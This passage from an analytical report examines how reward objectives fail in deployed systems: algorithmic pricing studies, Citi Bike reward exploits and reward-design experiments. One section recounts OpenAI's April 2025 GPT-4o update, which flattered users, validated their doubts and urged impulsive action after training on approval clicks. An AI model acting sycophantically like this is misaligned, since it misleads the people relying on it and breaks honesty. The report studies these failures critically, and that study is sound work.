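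The absolute effect was modest. Health workers had 300 women to call each week for six weeks, or 1,800 calls in all. Counting each woman's weeks separately, the new version led to 560 more weeks in which a woman heard more than 30 seconds of a message than there would have been without calls. That is about one extra week for every three calls.

SAHELI went into service in April 2022 and had served more than 350,000 mothers by 2024. Listening was only a proxy for better health, so in *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether the calls also changed what women knew and did. They randomly divided 34,453 women into two groups. The system listed women to call in both groups, but health workers phoned only those listed in the first. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman belonged to then asked the listed women about their health and their babies.

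Dasgupta and colleagues highlight three results.

| Question | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Gave a birth weight of 2.5 kilograms or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The first result does not meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The researchers also found no significant difference in the answers to 19 other questions. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, two or more of the 22 comparisons would still be significant about 30 per cent of the time. The results also come from only two of the three groups of women who enrolled in successive months. The researchers found no significant difference in the third group, and suggest that those women already listened so often that extra calls could add little.

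Another problem is that the researchers surveyed only women who had answered the health worker's call, about 77 per cent of those on the list, while the comparison group included women who might not have answered. People who answer calls may be more attentive to their health anyway, or easier to reach, which could make the calls look more effective than they were. An earlier analysis, *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024), included women who had not answered and did not find a significant effect.

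Verma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that better engagement "translates directly" into healthier behaviour. The survey gives some evidence that the calls help, but it does not show that listening is the cause, because a health worker may give useful advice during the call. It also compares calls with no calls, so it cannot show whether the system chose better than a simple rotation would have.

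ARMMAN's own rules limited the system too. Each woman could receive only one such call, and only if she had answered a recorded message in the previous four weeks. The charity wanted to avoid pestering women and wasting calls on dead numbers, but the second rule also excluded anyone who had lost access to a phone for a month. Because ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) checks fairness using income and education, which could miss discrimination between women with similar incomes and schooling.

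Verma and colleagues mention later research that uses large language models to help managers without programming skills change such a programme's priorities. A manager might ask in plain language for more calls to women with little schooling, and the model would turn the request into a new reward function. Someone would still have to check that the function matched the request.

### Who set the objective

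Public bodies and charities relied on proxies as much as companies did. The payment scheme in Mainz counted accepted offers, and ARMMAN's system counted weeks of listening. Neither organisation exists to increase these counts, so a proxy that failed would defeat the organisation's own purpose. Lyft, by contrast, earns money from fares, so its reward could serve the company well while leaving drivers with higher fuel costs or some neighbourhoods with longer waits.

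Ownership may help explain what the organisations measured afterwards. ARMMAN and its partners spent years studying whether more listening led to better health, and published the results for the group in which they found no significant difference. Lyft's published results are mainly about passengers and revenue. But ownership does not explain everything. DiDi is also a company, but it measured drivers' income in its trial, and the Mainz pilot had a public operator but did not measure whether people could find a bike.

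A public purpose also did not necessarily give the people affected a say in the reward. Mainz's cyclists answered a survey about how far they would walk and for how much money, and ARMMAN's staff shaped the rules for calls. Such input helps make a system work, but it is different from asking cyclists which stations deserve the budget, or asking mothers whether the women who are hardest to reach should come first.

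## Observational studies of prices, recommendations and bike access

Lyft could test its dispatch system by switching it on and off, but outside researchers cannot do this with the software they study in everyday use. They have to find a comparison in existing records, such as between towns where every petrol station bought pricing software and towns where only one did, and then argue that nothing else explains the difference. Economists call this argument an identification strategy. It works best where sellers have to publish their prices or bids.

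### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public authority within a minute. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used these records to test whether pricing software weakens competition. The data cover 16,027 stations from 2016 to 2018, and the software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

They had to infer which stations had bought the pricing software, because fuel companies and software vendors keep this secret. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a competitor. Any one of these could change for many reasons, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two changed within four weeks. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, most in mid-2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), who summarise a later version of the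 study in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report a stricter count of about 20 per cent. That version replaced the size of price changes with reactions to oil prices and local weather.

Adopters may also differ from other stations. A manager who expects a good year might be more willing to pay for software, and that station's margins would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a headquarters that subsidises software for hundreds of stations is probably not responding to one station's prospects.

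In the 2021 draft, margins did not change significantly after adoption at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent, and the pump price rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. In an earlier working paper, Assad had put the rise in margins at 28 per cent, so the estimate depends on how the researchers define adoption and set up the comparison. The pattern has been more stable, and the published article (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) also finds that margins in markets with two or three stations rise only if every station adopts.

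The highest prices at stations without competitors fell, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the software simply forecasts demand better. Better forecasts should have benefited those stations too.

Other changes in 2017 are harder to rule out. For example, a headquarters that paid for software might have introduced a new pricing policy at the same time. The researchers partly address this by predicting adoption from local broadband quality instead, which gave similar but somewhat larger effects. Their definition of adoption is another weakness. If two managers began to follow each other's price cuts within minutes, both stations could show enough sudden changes to count as adopters, even if neither had bought the software. This is unlikely to be the general explanation, since most of the changes came just as the software reached the market.

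### Was it reinforcement learning?

Some of the evidence suggests that the pricing algorithms were learning. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted them, and a station then became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. The simulated sellers that learned to collude punished price cuts in a similar way.

However, those sellers took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, while a station that changed its price ten times a day would make only 3,650 changes a year. If the German software learned to collude, it must have learned much faster or done most of its training elsewhere. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the German margins developed over a couple of years, about as long as human petrol sellers took to coordinate in an earlier study. It warns that such mismatches with the simulations may weaken the evidence.

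Vendors' descriptions are inconclusive. The Danish company a2i Systems has published an outline of its pricing software, which uses a neural network to predict results from prices, sales, traffic and other conditions, then sets a price. The outline does not mention experimenting with prices. Assad and colleagues think it sounds closer to passive learning from past data, which cannot lead to collusion if the software optimises only the present sale. Software that plans a series of prices might still weaken competition without RL, because it can respond to a price cut within minutes. In any case, a2i told the researchers it had never operated in Germany.

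Clark and Ershov make the general remark that many pricing algorithms will use RL, but they did not observe this at the stations. They also could not see whether competing stations used the same program. Two programs that learn separately pose a different problem from one vendor that collects data from both stations.

Prices can rise with much simpler software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews studies of online retail, including one by Musolff that found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Another, by Brown and MacKay, found that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, all sellers' prices rise. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) points out that the programs in such studies typically apply a fixed rule to a competitor's price and do not learn.

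### Apartment rents in the United States

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim relied on conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which property managers used it or a competing product, LRO. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used one of the two.

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it. In the recovery, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. Some renters therefore benefited from software that reacted quickly to a weak market.

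Landlords who used the software charged higher rents and had more empty apartments where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same software. If it only helped landlords adjust to the market rent faster, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers needed another way to distinguish coordination from cost.

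The researchers estimated how renters choose between apartments, then used those estimates to calculate landlords' costs under two theories of pricing. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,430. If each landlord maximises only its own profit, renters' behaviour might imply a markup of $440 and a cost of $990. If all users of the software maximise their joint profit, the implied markup might be $465 and the cost $965. Nobody outside the company sees the true cost, but it should not depend on factors such as how many similar apartments are nearby, so the better theory is the one whose implied costs are less closely related to those factors.

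The test favoured the explanation that users of the same software maximise their joint profit, but found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. It found no significant result for the combined company after RealPage bought LRO in 2017. The researchers attribute this to the two products remaining separate.

The size of the effect is less certain. In their paper, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination adds $25 a month to the rent of each apartment, less than 2 per cent of the average rent in the ten cities they studied. Their slides from the same month give $53. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated $70 a month, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary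 by the housing organisation NLIHC. For the 4.2 million apartments in Calder-Wang and Kim's calculation, $25 a month comes to about $1.3 billion a year (the paper gives $1.5 billion), and $70 a month comes to about $3.5 billion.

PYMNTS presents an argument for expecting a small figure, from work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol on markets with fixed capacity. When nearly every apartment is full, a landlord who raises the rent loses few tenants to competitors, because they have little room for them. Coordinating with competitors then adds little profit.

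The strongest alternative explanation to collusion is pooled information. In economic theory, shared data can change prices even when every landlord acts alone. For example, a landlord who learns that the neighbouring buildings are full may raise the rent. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two effects in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

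None of this establishes that RealPage used RL. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to its algorithms. According to the company's description, which they reproduce, the software first analyses a building's rents and vacancies, then uses other landlords' data to estimate how renters respond to price. That sounds more like prediction plus optimisation than learning by trial and error.

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. Under the main terms, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent, may train its models on confidential data only if it is at least twelve months old, and must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department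 In Software Steering Suit*. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026. North Carolina's separate case was still active at the time, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

Renters also sued, and the defendants included dozens of landlords. In October 2026 a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements of about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). That is about $86 before legal fees for each of the 4.2 million apartments, or less than four months of the extra rent at the lowest estimate. The settlement total does not measure harm. According to the July notice from the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), the defendants denied wrongdoing and the court had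 not decided who was right.

### Grid batteries in Australia

Researchers studying petrol prices and rents can see only what sellers charged. In Australia's main electricity market, they can see each battery's bids every five minutes and recalculate the price that different bids would have produced. Eschenbaum (2026) matched these bids to the companies whose software made them in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, control two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider he could identify.

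Batteries with the same software tend to raise and lower their bids together. This could be innocent, because a shortage of power gives them all a reason to bid higher. Eschenbaum therefore tested whether each battery behaved as if it were maximising:

own profit + λ × profit of other owners' batteries that use the same software

At λ = 0 the battery's objective counts only its own profit, and at λ = 1 it gives its competitors' profit equal weight. Suppose a battery could earn another $100 by offering more power, but this would lower the price and reduce the other batteries' profit by $150. It would make the offer at λ = 0 but not at λ = 1, where the offer counts as a $50 loss.

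During the evening peak, the estimate of λ was close to 1 only where one provider's software controlled more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Below that share, Eschenbaum found no sign that batteries took competitors' profits into account. The median effect on the price was $1.28 per megawatt-hour, and he estimates the total cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, assuming that nobody else would have changed their bids.

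The most plausible innocent explanation for the bids is that a battery held power back to sell later. Eschenbaum estimated the value of waiting and found that hidden costs would have to be implausibly large to explain the bids. He also formed 500 comparison groups of batteries with similar size but different software. None explained the bids as well as the groups that shared a provider.

This is stronger evidence about behaviour than the petrol study's, but it does not show which method the software uses either. Eschenbaum describes software that calculates the best bids from an owner's goals and limits, which could be RL or conventional optimisation equally well.

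### Recommendations

There are at least some documented cases of RL in online recommendations. One is Facebook's notification system, whose aim Whittlestone and colleagues describe as greater personal relevance. Several proxies could stand in for that objective. Rewarding the system for clicks might favour an alarming message that gets an immediate response, while rewarding it when people keep notifications on might favour sending fewer messages.

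YouTube's learned policy was only one part of the system that chose videos, so its effects are difficult to isolate. If viewers became angrier or watched for longer, another part could have been the cause.

Ranking by engagement does not require RL. For example, a site could randomly give each user one of three feeds and measure how long they stay.

| Feed | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 40 |
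| Posts with the highest predicted engagement now | 50 |
| RL policy that maximises engagement over several weeks | 52 |

A study that compared only the first and last feeds would find a difference of 12 minutes, of which ten come from ranking by engagement and two from planning ahead. The same division applies to harms such as polarisation. In the simulations of preference shift, a recommender with no foresight also changed users' tastes, though less than the RL agent did.

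Outsiders can rarely run this comparison. They can create automated accounts that differ in a single click and record how the recommendations diverge. This isolates the click's effect on the feed, but it can't measure the feed's effect on opinions, because automated accounts have none. Records of real viewers don't isolate that effect either. A person who receives many partisan videos may have been looking for them, and the same interest could explain both the recommendations and any later change in that person's views. Even a company's own experiment can miss slow effects if it ends after a few weeks, or if people in different groups talk to one another.

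### Bike stations in Manhattan

Any rebalancing system has to work with the stations a city already has. In *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, Zhao and Luo (2026) measured how unevenly Citi Bike's stations are spread across Manhattan. The richest fifth of neighbourhoods, with incomes above $160,000, have 22.8 stations per 10,000 residents, while the poorest fifth, with incomes below $55,000, have 6.3. Between 2018 and 2024, new stations went mainly to high-income areas downtown and in midtown, and lower-income neighbourhoods in Upper Manhattan remained comparatively underserved. The Padua model uses distance from the centre as a stand-in for disadvantage, which would therefore be less misleading in Manhattan than in a city with poor districts next to the main railway station.

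These figures do not show what causes the gap. Offices may explain it better than income does, because many people commute to midtown. A district with 23 stations, 10,000 residents and 90,000 commuters has 23 stations per 10,000 residents but 2.3 per 10,000 people who might want a bike at noon. Zhao and Luo's comparison does not adjust for this. It also counts stations instead of working bikes, and it does not show whether access differs by race among neighbourhoods with similar incomes.

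A distant station is a problem for residents, though, whatever the reason for its location. A rebalancing agent's reward can also fail to account for that distance. Suppose 5 per cent of riders in a rich district and 5 per cent in a poor one fail to find a bike. The Gini index of those failure rates is zero, even if the rich district has almost four times as many stations per resident. The failure rates leave out people who live too far from any station to try renting a bike.

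Zhao and Luo warn that planners can make the gap worse by placing stations where past ridership predicts the most demand. A neighbourhood with few stations produces few trips, so planners who follow the forecast give it few new stations. They propose a forecasting model that penalises differences in predicted demand per person between richer and poorer areas, and a bonus for poorer areas when planners choose sites. The size of that bonus is a political choice. Their method uses supervised prediction followed by a scoring rule, not RL, and it shares the bike simulations' problem of missing riders.

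### Inferring a reward from its effects

Eschenbaum's λ comes close to a reward function inferred from behaviour, but it describes only the batteries' bids, and different programs could produce the same bids. A vendor might have written a reward that sums its customers' profits. Each battery might instead be rewarded only for its own profit and have learned that undercutting leads to lower prices later. The simulated sellers that learned to collude had this kind of reward. A fixed rule could also keep bids high without any reward.

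These possibilities call for different remedies. Rewriting the reward would help in the first case. It would do little in the second, where the reward is already only the owner's profit, so a regulator would have to change what competitors can observe or how the software learns. In the third case, there is no reward to rewrite. The RealPage settlement restricts data and features, so it can take effect without anyone outside the company knowing what the software maximises.

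Bike schemes have the same problem. A shortage of bikes in a poor district could come from a reward based only on total trips, from a system trained with a fair reward but incomplete demand records, or from a decision about station sites made years before the scheme used any software. An outsider can measure the shortage by counting bikes, but would need the reward, the training data and the history of the stations to tell which cause to address.

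## Case reports of rewards that failed in use

Citi Bike, New York's bike-sharing scheme, gives members points for moving bikes to where other riders need them. Its app shows how many points each station currently offers, so part of the reward is public. In 2024, news outlets reported that a few members had been collecting points without helping anyone find a bike. A year later, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, but in that case only the company could see the reward.

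### How Bike Angels sets its points

Citi Bike's agreements with the city require it to sell annual memberships, so it cannot simply raise the price of a ride when bikes run short. *Analytics and Bikes* (Freund, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) describes an alternative that researchers proposed in 2015 to Motivate, which then ran Citi Bike. Members would earn points for rides that helped balance the stations, much as cyclists in the Mainz pilot earned cash. The programme became known as Bike Angels.

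The points depend on a forecast. For each station, a model estimates how many people over the coming hours will find no bike to rent or no empty dock for the bike they are returning. The value of one more bike is how much it lowers that number. Suppose a station is forecast to turn away 6 people if it has no bikes now, 5.2 with one bike, 4.6 with two and 4.2 with three. The first bike is then worth 0.8, the second 0.6 and the third 0.4. At a station that is about to fill up, another bike has a negative value.

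In the first trial, the organisers decided in advance which stations would earn points in each rush hour. Chung, Freund and Shmoys analysed the results in a 2018 paper, which Freund and colleagues summarise. Most of the points went to helpful rides, but a noticeable share went to rides that made no difference or made the imbalance worse. The researchers calculated that updating the points every 15 minutes would have rewarded exactly the right rides, and that hourly updates would have been more than 97.5 per cent as efficient. Citi Bike switched to points based on current conditions in the summer of 2017. It updated them every 30 minutes at first, according to Cornell University's *Need a ride?*, and later every 15.

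This calculation used records of people who had been offered fixed points, which they could not change by moving bikes. It could therefore test how well the new points fitted the old behaviour, but not how people would behave once their own rides affected the points.

For several years the programme seemed to work well. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Reimagining Bike Sharing* (2018) reports that it accounted for over 10 per cent of the bikes rebalanced in New York on busy days. MIT Sloan's *Innovating for a smoother ride* (2019) cites Motivate as saying that, a year later, it accounted for about 30 per cent of all rebalancing. Freund and colleagues estimated that achieving the same effect with vehicles would cost more than $1 million a year and add 500 tons of emissions.

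### Station flipping on Broadway

Christopher Maag described the exploit in the New York Times in September 2024, in a report that *Gaming a bike sharing algorithm* (2024) quotes at length. Taking a bike from a completely full station earned up to four points, and docking it at an empty one earned up to four more. Members who moved at least four bikes in 24 hours had their points tripled. Lyft, which had taken over the scheme, paid 20 cents a point, so the most that one ride could earn was:

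(4 + 4) × 3 × $0.20 = $4.80

Seven riders met at the Broadway and 53rd Street bike station at 10:00 on a Tuesday morning in August. Each rode a bike one block east to the Seventh Avenue station, docked it, ran back and took another. By 10:14 the Broadway station was empty and the Seventh Avenue station was full. At 10:15 the reward points changed, and the riders began taking the bikes back, earning $4.80 for each.

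They could then repeat the process. If they refilled Broadway and emptied Seventh Avenue by 10:30, the next update would again offer the maximum for riding east. They might go unpaid for only the first 15 minutes. After that, a rider who managed five trips between updates would earn $24 every 15 minutes.

Maag reported possible earnings of $6,000 a month, which would take at least 1,250 rides, or about 42 a day. Mark Epperson, an actor who took part, told Fox 5 NY in *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big* that he had made $1,000 to $2,000 a month over the summer. He said some others who did nothing else made as much as $7,000 or $8,000.

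After two rounds the bikes were back where they had started. Meanwhile, anyone who wanted a bike on Broadway at 10:14 had to walk a block to find one, and anyone returning a bike to Seventh Avenue had nowhere to put it. Lyft was paying for this harm, though it was small for each person because the other station was so close.

### Why a round trip earned money

The three-bike example shows which rules made this possible. Riders take all three bikes from the station and later return them, and the operator pays according to the forecast.

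| Payment rule | Taking three bikes away | Bringing them back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract for harm, pay for help | −1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pay for help only, with a new value after every ride | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pay for help only, with the value fixed until the next update | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Citi Bike's rules resembled the last row. *Earning points with Bike Angels* explains that a ride from a station that needs bikes earns zero points rather than a negative number. Between updates, every bike that reached the empty station earned the same rate as the first, even as the station filled up. More frequent updates would have removed this excess reward (0.6 in the example), but a round trip would still have earned 1.8.

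Citi Bike paid riders each time they reduced a station's need for bikes or docks and charged them nothing when they increased it. If it had paid only for rides that helped someone else find a bike or a dock, riders would have earned nothing by emptying a station in order to refill it. But the operator can't easily tell which later customer benefited from which ride. It could wait to pay until someone else rented the bike, though that person could be the rider's friend.

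Subtracting points for harmful rides might drive ordinary commuters out of the programme, because they often ride in the unhelpful direction and would lose points for going to work. A group could also make the harmful rides on one account and collect the rewards on another. In the version of the rules that Person describes from his own experience in *My Grueling Quest To Buy A Switch 2 By Riding Citi Bikes*, the penalty was weaker, and a ride in the wrong direction only ended the streak that tripled a member's points. But because the points stayed the same between updates, riders could empty a station that the app still showed as neutral and keep their streak.

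Riders learned to exploit this reward by trying different moves, seeing which earned points and repeating those. There is no evidence that Bike Angels itself uses RL. Freund and colleagues describe a demand model fitted to past records and a formula that turns its forecasts into points. The riders were reward hacking in the ordinary sense, since they scored highly while defeating the objective. Their behaviour is evidence about the reward, not about what RL software would do with it, although a truck agent with the same reward would have the same incentive. The simulated truck in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not have that incentive, because its reward subtracted as much for creating a shortage as it added for ending one.

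### Lyft's response

Operators already knew about a simpler version of the trick. In 2021 Chicago's Divvy scheme warned members that they could lose points for riding the same bike back and forth between two stations, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *Details on how to earn ride credit and schwag* (2021). That warning did not cover a group moving dozens of different bikes.

In late August 2024 Lyft wrote to members, including Epperson, asking them to stop. Epperson told Fox 5 NY that they had stopped. Maag's full article, which TricycleMichael copied to a cycling forum in *NYC side hustle on bikes*, leaves this less certain. Maag reported that people watching an independent map of the stations saw the same pattern at the same two stations in September. By 10:04 one morning, 22 of the 77 bikes on Broadway had gone and 31 had appeared on Seventh Avenue. Several members also told Maag that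 they remembered flipping from before the Covid pandemic and that Lyft had tolerated it for years.

Lyft's *Bike Angels Terms & Conditions* (November 2024) forbid members to move bikes between stations in a way that increases the available points. They also forbid a chain of rides that earns more than "a single ride of the same net effect on the system". A round trip has no net effect, so this rule puts the first row of the table into a contract. A contract rule is easier to write than a formula because people can understand its purpose.

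The contract has a drawback for members, though, because Lyft decides "in its sole discretion" whether someone has broken it. A member who makes two honest deliveries between the same stations may look much like a flipper. The security researcher Bruce Schneier suggested in *Hacking the “Bike Angels” System for Moving Bikeshares* (2024) that Lyft could find flippers in its data and ban them, as long as it avoided accusing innocent riders. Readers of his post proposed changing the points at random times, or offering fewer points for an empty station with a full one nearby.

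Lyft also seems to have changed the programme. Person reports that the points now depend partly on how many bikes a station has usually held, and that gift cards have replaced cash. He adds that the value of 1,000 points fell from $200 to $150, although Citi Bike's undated *Rewards* page lists gift cards of up to $200. Using a station's past numbers makes flipping harder, because fifteen minutes of riding barely changes the average. However, Person finds that some stations now offer points that don't match the number of bikes there, which makes the points a less accurate guide to where bikes are needed that morning.

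Some people thought the riders had done nothing wrong. In TricycleMichael's copy of the article, one of the riders replies that if Lyft wants something else, it can change the algorithm. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, sympathised with people who did useful work for the company without the holidays and health insurance its employees receive. The reward helped the riders earn a living even though it failed to keep Lyft's stations balanced.

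### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main language model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, a process that took around 24 hours.

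Unlike Bike Angels, this system used RL. During training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training program makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under responses.

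OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. The company believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a signal can do this even if the old one remains. Suppose a frank response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

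| Share of the reward based on approval | Frank response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

When approval makes up a quarter of the reward, the frank response still scores higher. If a second change gives another quarter to a signal that favours agreement just as strongly, the flattering response scores higher. Testing either change alone would not reveal the problem. Similarly, OpenAI reports that its improvements to memory, fresher data and use of feedback had each looked beneficial, but it thinks that in combination they may have made the model more flattering.

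OpenAI's explanation became more cautious within days. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account on 2 May called the findings an "early assessment" and listed several changes that might have contributed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, mentions only the feedback, which makes the cause sound more certain than OpenAI did.

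### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

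That comparison was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same measure as the reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, by which of two responses people prefer, and by how much they use the product. If training has made a model better at winning approval, it will do better on a test of approval whether or not its advice has improved. Someone who gets an enthusiastic response to a bad business plan may click the thumbs-up and not lose any money until months later.

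Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but the company chose to rely on the favourable figures over their impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try new versions earlier and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. The company's two statements cannot show how well it kept these commitments.

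Long-term satisfaction may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, even though it would include the regret of the person whose business failed. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation of recommendations, the agent that planned further ahead changed people's tastes more than the short-sighted one. A model that taught people to enjoy flattery could likewise earn high ratings from them for years.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a later theoretical paper, gives a general reason to expect this kind of failure. It describes spurious features that earn approval without making a response better, and flattery could be one of them. The paper does not test GPT-4o, so it makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

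### What a single case can establish

Both failures mainly affected the companies' own customers. In 2026, RL-trained agents pursuing a score in an evaluation also affected outside organisations. Each case shows that such a failure can happen in use, but not how often, because people report striking failures and seldom write about rewards that worked or failed unnoticed.

Even within Bike Angels, the total cost of flipping is uncertain. A Lyft spokesman put the number of flippers at fewer than 10, according to TricycleMichael's copy of the article. *A community for all Bike Angels*, which Jess wrote on behalf of the programme's own team, gives about 50,000 members in New York. If both figures are right, fewer than one member in 5,000 exploited the reward. Ten riders earning $6,000 every month would collect $720,000 a year, compared with the $1 million or more that the programme was saving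 in 2019. At $1,500 a month each, they would collect $180,000. Some of that money would be for useful rides, and the programme has changed since 2019, so it is unclear from the reports whether flipping used up much of the saving.

The cause of the failure is better established for Lyft's bike points on Broadway than for GPT-4o. On Broadway, the rules for points were public, a reporter watched the riders, and anyone with a map of the stations could see the bikes move, so the explanation does not depend on Lyft's word. For GPT-4o, almost everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI. A better test would be to train the April version again without the thumbs-up signal, leave everything else the same, and see whether the flattery disappeared. OpenAI did not report this experiment in its statements, and nobody outside the company had the model, reward signals and feedback needed to run it.

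## Studies of the people who write and live under objectives

Reports of failed rewards seldom describe how people chose the formula. To find out, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people think aloud as they wrote rewards for a simple task. Other researchers have asked the people an algorithm affects what its objective should be.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

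The participants came from four American research universities. More than half were doctoral students, and all had used RL in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal was for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger.

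A reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants could have copied the measure of success, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97 per cent wrote something more elaborate.

| Agent's condition | Measure of success | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | 0.5 |
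| Neither | 1 | 1 |

With this participant's reward, an agent that stays at the water earns about 0.5 a step while hungry. If it reaches the food, it earns 1 a step for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, a gain of about 5 over staying at the water. It then walks back hungry and thirsty, earning 0.55 a step less than it would at the water. Over a three-step walk it loses 1.65, so eating is worthwhile. Over a nine-step walk it loses 4.95, which cancels the gain, and on about six trips in ten it gets thirsty before reaching the food, so its best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

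This kind of mistake was common. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53 per cent of participants had failed to express the task. Most had assigned numbers according to how good each condition was in itself. But an agent adds up its rewards over time, so a modest reward that it can collect at every step may total more than a larger one that takes effort to reach. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned this.

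Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, by which they mean rewards that suit one algorithm and fail with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layout, 15 (68 per cent) had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test is harsh, because someone who tried four rewards had three abandoned rewards compared under three algorithms, and so nine chances to fail.

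Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a larger experiment without human participants. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did, then repeated the exercise after changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. A reward that engineers have tuned by trial and error may therefore stop working when a supplier updates the learning software, even though the formula a council approved has not changed.

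Most designers seem to work by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process did the same. Booth and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. In a public system, the version that states the task is the one worth publishing and debating, for instance in a Reward Report. Engineers could then test every revision of the learning version against it.

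Professional teams probably make such mistakes less often than the participants in this one-hour exercise, who were mostly students, because the teams have months to test a reward. But unlike those teams, the participants had the advantage of knowing exactly what counted as success.

### Matching a reward to someone else's wishes

Engineers often write rewards on behalf of someone who knows the service but not RL. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a way to check whether a reward matches that person's wishes. The person ranks several complete runs of the system, and a program compares this ranking with the one the reward implies. If neither ranking has ties, the score is:

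score = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

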